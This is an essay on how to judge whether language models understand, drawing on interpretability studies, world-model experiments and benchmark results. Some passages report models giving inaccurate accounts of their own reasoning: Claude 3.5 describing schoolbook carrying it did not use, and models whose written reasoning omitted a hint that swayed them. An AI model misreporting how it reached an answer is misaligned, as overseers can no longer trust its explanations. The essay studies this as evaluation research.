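*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) develops the view in detail for language models. It starts from the idea that to understand is to see connections, and distinguishes three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, such as different descriptions of a bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects things that happen to be related, such as the bridge and its city. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Each tier depends on a mechanism inside the model, which researchers try to find through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's output.

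Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because the network uses each one for many purposes. Templeton and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second network to rebuild the activations from a much larger set of components, only a few of which could be active at once. Many of these components, known as features, matched recognisable topics. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a picture or a description in English or another language. It reached its highest values only for that bridge.

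A feature could track the bridge without affecting what the model writes. To test this, the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model normally answered questions about its physical form by saying that it had none, but now it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables. It also steered conversations about other topics back to the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature works much as a concept does, since it unites many appearances of one thing and affects what the model writes. The experiment shows that the feature can control the output. It is weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversations, where its value is far lower.

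Beckmann and Queloz use the game Othello to discuss facts that change. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, even when the researchers left a quarter of the tree of possible games out of its training.

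To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained separate small networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the activations. The best probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. As Freeborn notes, similar probes failed on an untrained network, so the information came from learning. Simpler probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, did badly at first. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then made them nearly perfect by asking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

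Both teams also altered the activations to change which disc the model had recorded on a square. The model then began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li and colleagues found this even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model uses its record of the board to choose moves. However, Nanda and colleagues found that it relied on this record less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough when few squares remain.

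### From memorising to a rule

The example of a principle concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this change "grokking".

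The researchers worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as a rotation, so that 113 steps make a full circle. The number 55 is a turn of about 175 degrees and 71 is a turn of about 226 degrees. Together they make 401 degrees, which is the same position as 41 degrees, the angle for 13. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is how many times faster than the basic circle this one turns. The right answer always scores 1, the highest possible value. But when k = 1, its neighbours score almost as much. A faster circle separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some distant numbers. The network solves this problem by adding the scores from five circles. Even two circles show how it works:

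| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score when k = 1 | Score when k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.097 | 0.901 |
| 62 | −0.914 | 0.998 | 0.084 |

The network learned this rule only when training included a penalty for large parameters. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than a compact rule does, so the penalty favours the rule, much as the compression criterion favours a formula over a table.

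Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the rotation mechanism formed first, and that the test score jumped to nearly perfect only later, as the penalty removed the memorised answers. On the internal-model view, the network may have begun to understand modular addition while it was still failing the test. On the ability view, it didn't yet understand, although anyone who looked inside could have predicted that it soon would.

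The two views also differ on the finished network, which does better by the internal-model standard. Beckmann and Queloz think its mechanism satisfies the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unites many facts under a true principle and extends to new cases. But the network can only output a number. It can't explain a sum or describe what would happen on a clock with 100 hours, so it would fail most of the test that Barman and colleagues propose.

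### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn sets out what the right internal model would have to be like. An agent has "systematic understanding" of a property of some target to the extent that:

1. part of the agent works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
2. this model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. suitable bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target;
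4. the agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Omar, the student who can work out how bodies fall on the Moon, meets all four conditions for the distance a body falls. His model is the law plus what he knows about gravity. His bridge principles link t to the seconds on a stopwatch and d to the metres on a tape measure. For a neural network, the bridge principles include the software that turns measurements into inputs and outputs into answers. Freeborn counts this software as part of the agent, but only if its rules are fixed in advance and run automatically. Otherwise an observer could make almost any system seem to understand by choosing a clever interpretation of its output afterwards.

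Freeborn built two systems to predict where Mars appears in the sky, using a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations. The baseline system took a date and returned a position, so it learned two curves through the recorded points. It reproduced the observations and filled the gaps between them. It also captured some real regularities, such as the times when Mars seems to move backwards, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit.

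The Keplerian system had to produce its answers using an ellipse. Training could adjust the ellipse's size, shape, orientation and timing, and fixed geometry converted the result into a position in the sky. The trained system had a Martian year of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

Both systems understand something by Freeborn's conditions, but only the Keplerian system tracks the shape of the orbit. As Freeborn admits, its designer helped it a great deal by building in the ellipse, the Sun's position and Kepler's rule for the planet's speed. The case shows that the form in which a system must give its answers can determine whether it models an orbit or only a curve, but it doesn't show that a network would find the right kind of model by itself.

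Freeborn suspects that, by default, networks usually end up with something between a table and a theory. According to the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", they often have real understanding, but in fragments. A network may handle different parts of a subject with separate local rules, each fairly reliable where it applies, and a small change in the question can switch it to a rule that works badly. Training encourages this because it proceeds by small improvements, and once the errors are small, there is little pressure to replace the separate rules with a single principle. Modular addition was an exception because the penalty maintained that pressure and there was a simple rule to find.

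Much of human understanding is fragmentary too. Freeborn mentions a physicist who catches a ball without using Newton's laws and would probably miss it on the Moon. So understanding can be fragmentary, but it is then less like a scientific theory, which covers many cases with a few principles. Freeborn's examples are small networks with well-defined tasks, and it remains unclear how far the hypothesis applies to large language models.

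### Good predictions from a poor model

Two studies found networks that predicted well without the internal model one would expect. The first, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), examined networks that had learned to give directions between places in Manhattan. The researchers drew the street map that a network's directions implied. They kept the real intersections and added a nonexistent street only when no real one could account for a route, but the map still contained impossible streets. They also drew maps from correct routes with random errors added, to test whether a network with the right map could have produced the same result by making a few mistakes. Such mistakes did not explain the incoherence.

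The second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around suns, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a network to predict the next position. The network had roughly 120 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and was trained on 20 billion tokens. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not encountered.

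Next they trained the network a little further, on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its orbit. By Newton's law the force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should have needed few examples to learn this. Instead its predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted those forces, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for different samples of the data.

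Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. They trained each network further on many small, invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that represents the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and usually treat them differently if they don't. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. This complicates the evidence from Othello-GPT, because a network may contain a record of the whole board, and even use it to choose moves, but rely on something cruder when it learns a new task.

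*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with orbits to how coordinates were encoded. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two. The network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues examined how it represented the points of a circular orbit, they found a fuzzy cloud.

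They gave the network plain coordinates instead of tokens, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it could use. With a long record of positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued it, as Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces.

A short record helps because of the form of Newton's laws. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are positions at equal intervals of length Δt, and a is the acceleration at x₂, then approximately

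x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + a(Δt)²

A stone that has fallen 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two will have fallen 2 × 19.6 − 4.9 + 9.8 = 44.1 metres after three, where the 9.8 comes from the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to supply the acceleration, which depends on the force, but a network that receives fifty can continue the curve without representing a force.

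These studies seem to support the internal-model view, since the networks predicted accurately despite having a poor model. But Vafa and colleagues tested the networks by setting new tasks and checking the answers, rather than relying on what they could find inside them. Someone who holds the ability view can therefore say that the orbit network lacked an ability, because it couldn't predict how the force would change if the planet were twice as far away. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that scored higher on their test did better when learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying state.

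In these cases, the right model and a wide range of abilities went together. That is a good reason to expect a system without the right model to fail somewhere, and to look for where. But it doesn't yet justify requiring the model as well as the abilities. To justify that, we would need a system that had every relevant ability but no suitable model, and the only clear example so far is Block's imaginary table.

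### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The two views can lead to different judgments of a real language model, as a simple sum shows. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, several mechanisms work at the same time. One estimates that the sum is around 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third that its last two digits are 95. Together they make 95 the most likely answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens.

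Whether this counts against the model depends on what it is supposed to understand. If it is supposed to understand arithmetic, it has done well on the ability view. Its answer is right, and carrying the 1 is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95. A person who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might justify it by adding up seven eights, and nobody would say they don't understand multiplication. If the model is supposed to understand its own workings, it fails the why-question, because its explanation of how it got the answer is false.

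On the internal-model view, a language model gets no credit for giving the schoolbook explanation of the sum, because that method didn't produce its answer. It may get some credit for the parallel mechanisms that did. Beckmann and Queloz point out that working with last digits is rather like carrying, although estimating the size of the sum is more of a rule of thumb. Freeborn counts language models' arithmetic as partial understanding, because they have learned real patterns, but ones that don't extend to all numbers. Studies found that earlier models failed more often as the numbers grew longer.

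The case also shows the risk in using explanations to shorten a test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggested that an agent that states a correct method for long multiplication shows how it would handle every such problem. An examiner who made the same assumption about Claude 3.5 would expect it to add numbers of any length in its head, because the schoolbook method works for all of them. The examiner should still include some long sums in the test.

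Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from plain memorisation to compact rules, and compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise. Bad mechanisms can override good ones. For example, researchers found a mechanism in language models that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms responded to the content. Beckmann and Queloz would say that such a model has some understanding of logic but doesn't deserve the trust we would place in a person who relied on the rule. An examiner could reach much the same verdict by including absurd premises in the test.

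### Whether to look inside

Psychologists once had a similar dispute about people. For roughly half a century, behaviourists held that only observable behaviour counted as scientific evidence, until a new generation began to study inner processes in the late 1950s. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI evaluation needs the same change. The reason is much the same as Block's: a correct answer can come from reasoning, memory or a shortcut, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which. Konigsberg asks evaluators to:

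- treat a high score as evidence of performance, and require separate evidence before calling it understanding;
- collect evidence about mechanisms, for instance by examining circuits, disabling components or altering questions;
- develop theories of how a system that reasons and a system that memorises would fail differently;
- follow how abilities develop during training.

Grokking is a good argument for the last of these, because a single test at the end would not have shown that the network had changed its method. Konigsberg is also right to distrust what models write about their own reasoning. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues, a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question influenced models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

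But some of Konigsberg's best evidence is behavioural. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and in some conditions the accuracy of models such as GPT-3.5 fell by more than 20 percentage points. They found this by changing the questions and checking the answers, although Konigsberg says they had to go beyond the behavioural framework. Shepard and Metzler also used behavioural evidence in a famous 1971 psychology experiment, which asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Responses took about a second longer for each extra 60 degrees of rotation. From this the researchers inferred, without observing the process, that people were turning the object in their minds. These examples are good reasons not to rely on a single score, but they don't show that evaluators have to examine a system's internal workings.

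Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't tell what an internal state is without observing how the system behaves in many situations. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. A barrister may act throughout a trial on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it. Whether the barrister believes the client is innocent or only accepts it, an inner state guides what the barrister says, and a probe that detected that state might not show which kind it was. To find out, we could see whether the state persisted when the stakes changed, perhaps over dinner after the trial.

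Friedman and Duede write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but the same difficulty arises for scientific understanding. Suppose researchers find an activation pattern in a language model that grows stronger as a planet's gravity increases. The pattern might represent gravity or the planet's mass, since heavier planets often have stronger gravity. Uranus could help distinguish the two, because it has more than 14 times the Earth's mass but slightly weaker gravity at the level of its clouds. The researchers would have to see how the pattern responds to Uranus, then alter the pattern and check whether the model's predictions about falling bodies change accordingly. Similarly, in the Othello experiments, simple probes seemed to show that the model had no clear record of the board until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels.

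The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Konigsberg accepts that behavioural evidence is indispensable, and Friedman and Duede don't want to abandon interpretability. Different mechanisms can produce the same answer, and an internal pattern can be interpreted in more than one way, so each kind of evidence helps to correct the other. It is therefore hard to treat an internal finding as a verdict independent of all performance, but such a finding can still correct a verdict based on performance, as the discovery of the polio virus corrected some diagnoses.

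Nobody can yet correct verdicts about language models in this way across whole subjects. Beckmann and Queloz describe mechanistic interpretability as a field with many intriguing results but little agreement on concepts and methods. Researchers still dispute whether networks like the one Templeton and colleagues trained find the features a language model really uses. Some of these features don't carry over to new data, and others may be statistical artefacts. If such a network found a feature for the Moon's weaker gravity, we would still have to change the planet in the question and check whether the feature and the answer both changed as they should.

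## How current AI systems perform, and what their scores show

Test scores are still the main evidence of how well language models understand whole subjects. The benchmark that Barman and colleagues proposed is unfinished, but other tests cover most of its question types. Some of the most revealing of these tests were run on models that have since been replaced, so their results are better evidence of how scores can mislead than of what current models can do.

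### Facts, and admitting ignorance

Current models can answer many what-questions, but they differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's tests a few weeks earlier, the rate was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

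A score that counts only correct answers, as in the 2024 proposal, doesn't show this difference. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses 59 per cent of the time and gives about 24 wrong answers, while the other guesses 4 per cent of the time and gives one or two. They get the same score, but a physicist would much rather rely on the second. Guessing also matters for understanding, since good answers to what-if questions require knowing when an explanation applies. But a high guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can't tell when it is unsure, because its training may have rewarded lucky guesses and given nothing for "I don't know".

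### Explanations and research problems

Explanations are hard to mark automatically, so large science tests mostly ask for conclusions. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,125 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from 43 research scenarios in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. One scenario involves working out a molecule's structure from its response to a magnetic field. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, scored 86 per cent on a widely used test of advanced science questions. Across the scenarios, GPT-5 averaged 66 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. It scored 85 per cent at planning how to make a molecule and 23 per cent at the magnetic-field task. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so these scores are a baseline from 2025.

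Song and colleagues also gave models eight research projects, in which a model proposes a hypothesis, receives the result of a simulation or calculation, and tries again. Scores on the questions only partly predicted success on the projects. No model did well on questions about transition metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. Yet within 100 suggestions, three models found the complex, out of 1.37 million candidates, whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. Conversely, the models did well on questions about planning how to make a molecule, but often failed to produce a valid plan with several steps.

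The success with metal complexes shows an ability to search, which doesn't require much understanding. Farmers, for example, bred sweeter apples for centuries by keeping the best trees, without knowing any genetics. Finding out whether a model understands why the best complex outperformed the others would require asking it to explain the result.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds in which particles obey unfamiliar laws. Models receive one score for predicting the particles' motion and another for explaining it. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.61 out of 1 for explanation and solved 26 per cent of the worlds at the first attempt. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.59 and solved 22 per cent, although it made smaller prediction errors. GPT-5.4, the previous version, averaged 0.29 and solved about 1 per cent, so scores like these can go out of date within months.

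### What would happen if

Some what-if questions, such as how a spring's period would change if its stiffness changed, have a single correct answer. Others, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have many acceptable answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) present WhatIfBench, a collection of 220 such open-ended questions from sources such as Quora and the *xkcd* "What If" pages. About half concern science and technology, and most of the others history and society.

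GPT-5.4 marked the answers in two ways. It split each answer into claims and calculated the share of causal links between them that the answer clearly stated. It also gave each answer marks from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the changed condition, covering the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two. The table compares these scores with the same models' scores on two older tests whose what-if questions have fixed answers.

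| Model | WhatIfBench (open answers) | IfQA (fixed answers) | CounterBench (fixed answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 91.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1% | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3% | 93.0% | 76.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0% | 89.7% | 80.0% |

The percentages don't measure the same thing, so the gap between 93 and 65 doesn't show how much harder open questions are. The faults in the weaker answers are more informative. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect, which occurred in 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. In addition, 15 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30 to 39 per cent of the other models' stopped addressing the changed condition. Newer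 versions of several of these models are in use and may do better.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first kind of mark measures whether an answer is coherent, not whether it is true. For example, the false claim "A hammer falls more slowly on the Moon because there is no air" could pass because it clearly states a causal link. The criteria for each question may catch such mistakes, but a test of scientific understanding would need to check explanations against the facts.

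Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, avoid this problem by checking predictions against simulated systems whose laws they know. A computer generates each system from a private starting number, so it can't have been described in any AI system's training data. In one simulation, an AI agent can measure two populations of microbes and has a limited budget for experiments, such as adding to one population or holding it fixed. The agent then writes a model of the system, and software fits the model's numbers to the data. The correct model includes two resources that the agent can't observe, each of which feeds one population and is used up by the other.

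The agent's model has to predict the results of new experiments. Some start from conditions outside the range the agent could explore, some involve interventions it could not perform, and many run ten times as long as a standard experiment. For most systems, the agent succeeds if the model's error is less than a tenth of the system's variation. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other AI models solved between 17 and 24. These results are from November 2026 and are among the most recent for what-if questions, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of the two leading AI models.

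Agents often failed even when they had enough data. In 268 of 490 failures, the experiments the agent had run would have been sufficient if it had been given the right form of model. Agents also tended to choose revisions that fitted their existing data better over ones that predicted better. On one system, an agent using a DeepSeek model reduced its error on the data it had by 76 per cent, but its final model made very inaccurate predictions when the populations started at higher levels.

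Some agents could apply an idea from one system to another, as the student Omar can apply what he knows about the Earth to the Moon. Agents that started with a correct model of one system solved a related system that shared a mechanism with it in 15 of 42 attempts, while agents without a correct model did so in 5 of 64. When the new system didn't share the mechanism, a correct model hardly helped. Agents with one succeeded in 2 of 42 attempts, and agents without one in 1 of 64.

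Of the 230 models that passed, 224 contained different terms from the true model, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Ji and colleagues accept these models because different equations can describe the same behaviour. But an agent that correctly predicts both populations using one hidden resource, when there are really two, will do well on what-if questions and may still wrongly explain why a population stopped growing. This is a good reason to ask why-questions as well, as Barman and colleagues do.

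### Questions nobody had answered

The hardest questions Barman and colleagues propose are ones no human can answer yet. AI systems have now answered some questions of this kind in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization, the study of how to find the best choice under given limits. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls them the two big open problems in the field. That month, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers.

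One of the optimization results concerns linear programming, which can find, for example, the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The number of arithmetic steps in the new method grows only moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the prices have. The other result concerns shapes with flat sides in many dimensions. A cube in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, but you can get from any corner to any other along at most 100 edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that all flat-sided shapes have such short paths between their corners, and the AI disproved it.

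No one could have leaked these answers. A proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, also confirmed the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems, but they don't give us a success rate, because a list of famous successes leaves out the failed attempts.

They also don't show whether the systems can explain what they proved. A proof can establish that something is true without showing why. In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map, partly by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and many of their colleagues found this unsatisfying. To test understanding of the Hirsch result, we could ask the system why short paths exist in cubes but not in the new shapes, and which changes to those shapes would restore the short paths. On the ability view, good answers would count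 as understanding, and a correct proof alone would be only part of it.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners (2026) raise a different objection. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They think companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy because people usually had to develop new ideas to do it, and others could then learn those ideas. It is less reliable if a machine can supply a solution that nobody learns from.

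The medallists' objection is mainly about what mathematicians gain, not about whether the machine understands. An AI system could understand a proof that no mathematician does, and mathematicians could come to understand a proof that a machine found without understanding it. The teaching test that Barman and colleagues propose fits the medallists' concern better than a list of solved problems, because it measures how much people learn. Researchers could test mathematicians on the Hirsch conjecture before and after they study the AI's solution.

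### From a score to an ability

To get from a score to an ability, we have to reason roughly as follows:

1. The system answered most of the questions on a test correctly.
2. It would do about as well on fresh questions of the same kind.
3. Questions of that kind represent everything the ability covers.
4. So the system has the ability.

Random sampling can support the second step, but no score can support the third. When we judge people, we base the third step on what we know about how people go wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

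They express this idea formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels each possible use of it as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every question in S right must have understood the concept. This holds only for interpretations in F. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, it can answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their argument makes Mitchell and Krakauer's warning about giving human exams to machines more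 precise.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

If test questions were in a model's training data, its score may be a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can answer only half of the other 70. It will score 30 + 35 = 65 per cent, although it would score 50 per cent on a comparable new test.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) compares eight language models' scores on old and new puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The original ConceptARC puzzles test 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and have been public since 2023. Mondorf and colleagues created 1,600 new puzzles for the same concepts. The models averaged 54 per cent on the public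 puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. Part of the gap may be because the models had seen the public puzzles in training, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, solvers often had to draw the answer as stripes over the original picture instead of as separate bars.

Training for a particular test can raise a score even when the exact questions stay secret. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network of 18 million parameters on only the new puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it answered all ten test grids correctly for only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58 per cent. The best language model, given three examples, managed 23 per cent. The small network had a real ability to apply those rules, but it could only produce grids, so its score is not evidence that it could explain the rules or reason about anything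 else.

Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices well, and some people took this as evidence that it could simulate human thinking. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested it in 2026 by replacing the task description with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been right for the original task. It had apparently learned which answers usually went with the rest of the text, and could score well without the instructions.

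Neither problem refutes the ability view. New questions can reveal memorised answers, and Liu and Ding revealed Centaur's weakness by changing the instructions and looking at its choices. But both problems are evidence against treating a score on a familiar test as the ability itself.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also get new questions right by using a rule that happens to work for them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 ConceptARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. OpenAI's o3 got 76 per cent of the grids right when it could use programming tools, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended, compared with about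 7 per cent for people.

In one puzzle, the solver had to find the colour in the middle of a row. The text version of the puzzles uses arbitrary numbers to stand for colours. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed listing the least common colours in numerical order and taking the second. This rule worked for all the examples and the test grid, but it would usually fail if someone renumbered the colours.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. People saw pictures while the models received numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct grids. A model may also have used a different rule from the one it stated, although more than 90 per cent of the grids the researchers checked for this matched the stated rule. All three models are from 2025 and have newer successors.

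These shortcuts are a problem for a test that scores only the grids, but not for the test that Barman and colleagues propose. Beger and colleagues in effect asked a why-question when they asked for a rule. An examiner could also have exposed Claude's rule with a what-if question, by changing the colour codes without changing the picture. Someone who had seen only the pictures might never think of renumbering the colours, so it helps to know how a model receives the puzzle.

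Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When the researchers gave o3 the puzzles as pictures, only 29 per cent of its grids were right, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It often had trouble reading the size of a grid from an image. An examiner who checked only the grids would have mistaken some of these visual errors for errors of reasoning.

Repeating a question with different details can show how reliably a model applies a rule. In the later study by Mondorf and colleagues, the best language model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered about 63 per cent of all test grids correctly. If it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, it would have got all of a puzzle's ten grids right for about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have done so for about 1 per cent (0.63¹⁰). It actually got all ten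 right for 23 per cent of the puzzles and at least one right for 93 per cent, so it seems to have had a partial or unsteady grasp of many rules. This model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which the study did not test.

### Definitions without use

The student Ruth can recite the law of falling bodies but can't apply it on the Moon. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for the same gap in seven language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave them three kinds of task and counted a model's mistakes only on concepts it had defined correctly.

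| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first rate so that random guessing between yes and no would give a rate of 1, which makes the rate look worse than it is. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a line that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the line didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme that clearly would be unlikely to make this mistake. The researchers relied on such examples, rather than scores from people who had taken the same test, to argue that people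 would do better.

All seven models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a similar test on newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with rules from grid puzzles instead of literary or economic concepts. Besides solving the puzzle in the ordinary way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

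- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether five new examples follow it;
- make up an example;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On 400 public puzzles, the three models named above solved 84 to 89 per cent in the ordinary way, but the five models in the study passed all five further tasks on 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent. Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, because a model that passes each one 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort, and nobody measured how often people would pass all five tasks.

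The researchers tested whether asking a model to use a rule in different ways reveals more failures than repeating the same task. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and retested it. Giving it each of the five tasks once revealed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while giving it one task five times did so in 20.2 per cent. The difference is modest, but it supports testing several uses of a rule.

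Models also sometimes contradicted rules they had stated correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its answer to that task disagreed with the program about four times in five. These disagreements show that the model had not simply misread the puzzle and applied the wrong rule consistently, though a high rate is almost inevitable because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer.

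Systems that can give a definition but can't apply it are a problem for anyone who treats a good definition as proof of understanding. The ability view predicts that a definition won't be enough, and tests of other abilities revealed the gap. But supporters of the view could explain away any failure by saying that the earlier test was too narrow and the ability was never there. To avoid this, they have to say before testing which uses of a rule count, how varied the cases should be and how many mistakes are acceptable. Otherwise, they could say that GPT-5.4 understood those 20 puzzles when it passed all five tasks the first time, then say it had never understood 15 of them after it failed at least one of ten further rounds on each.
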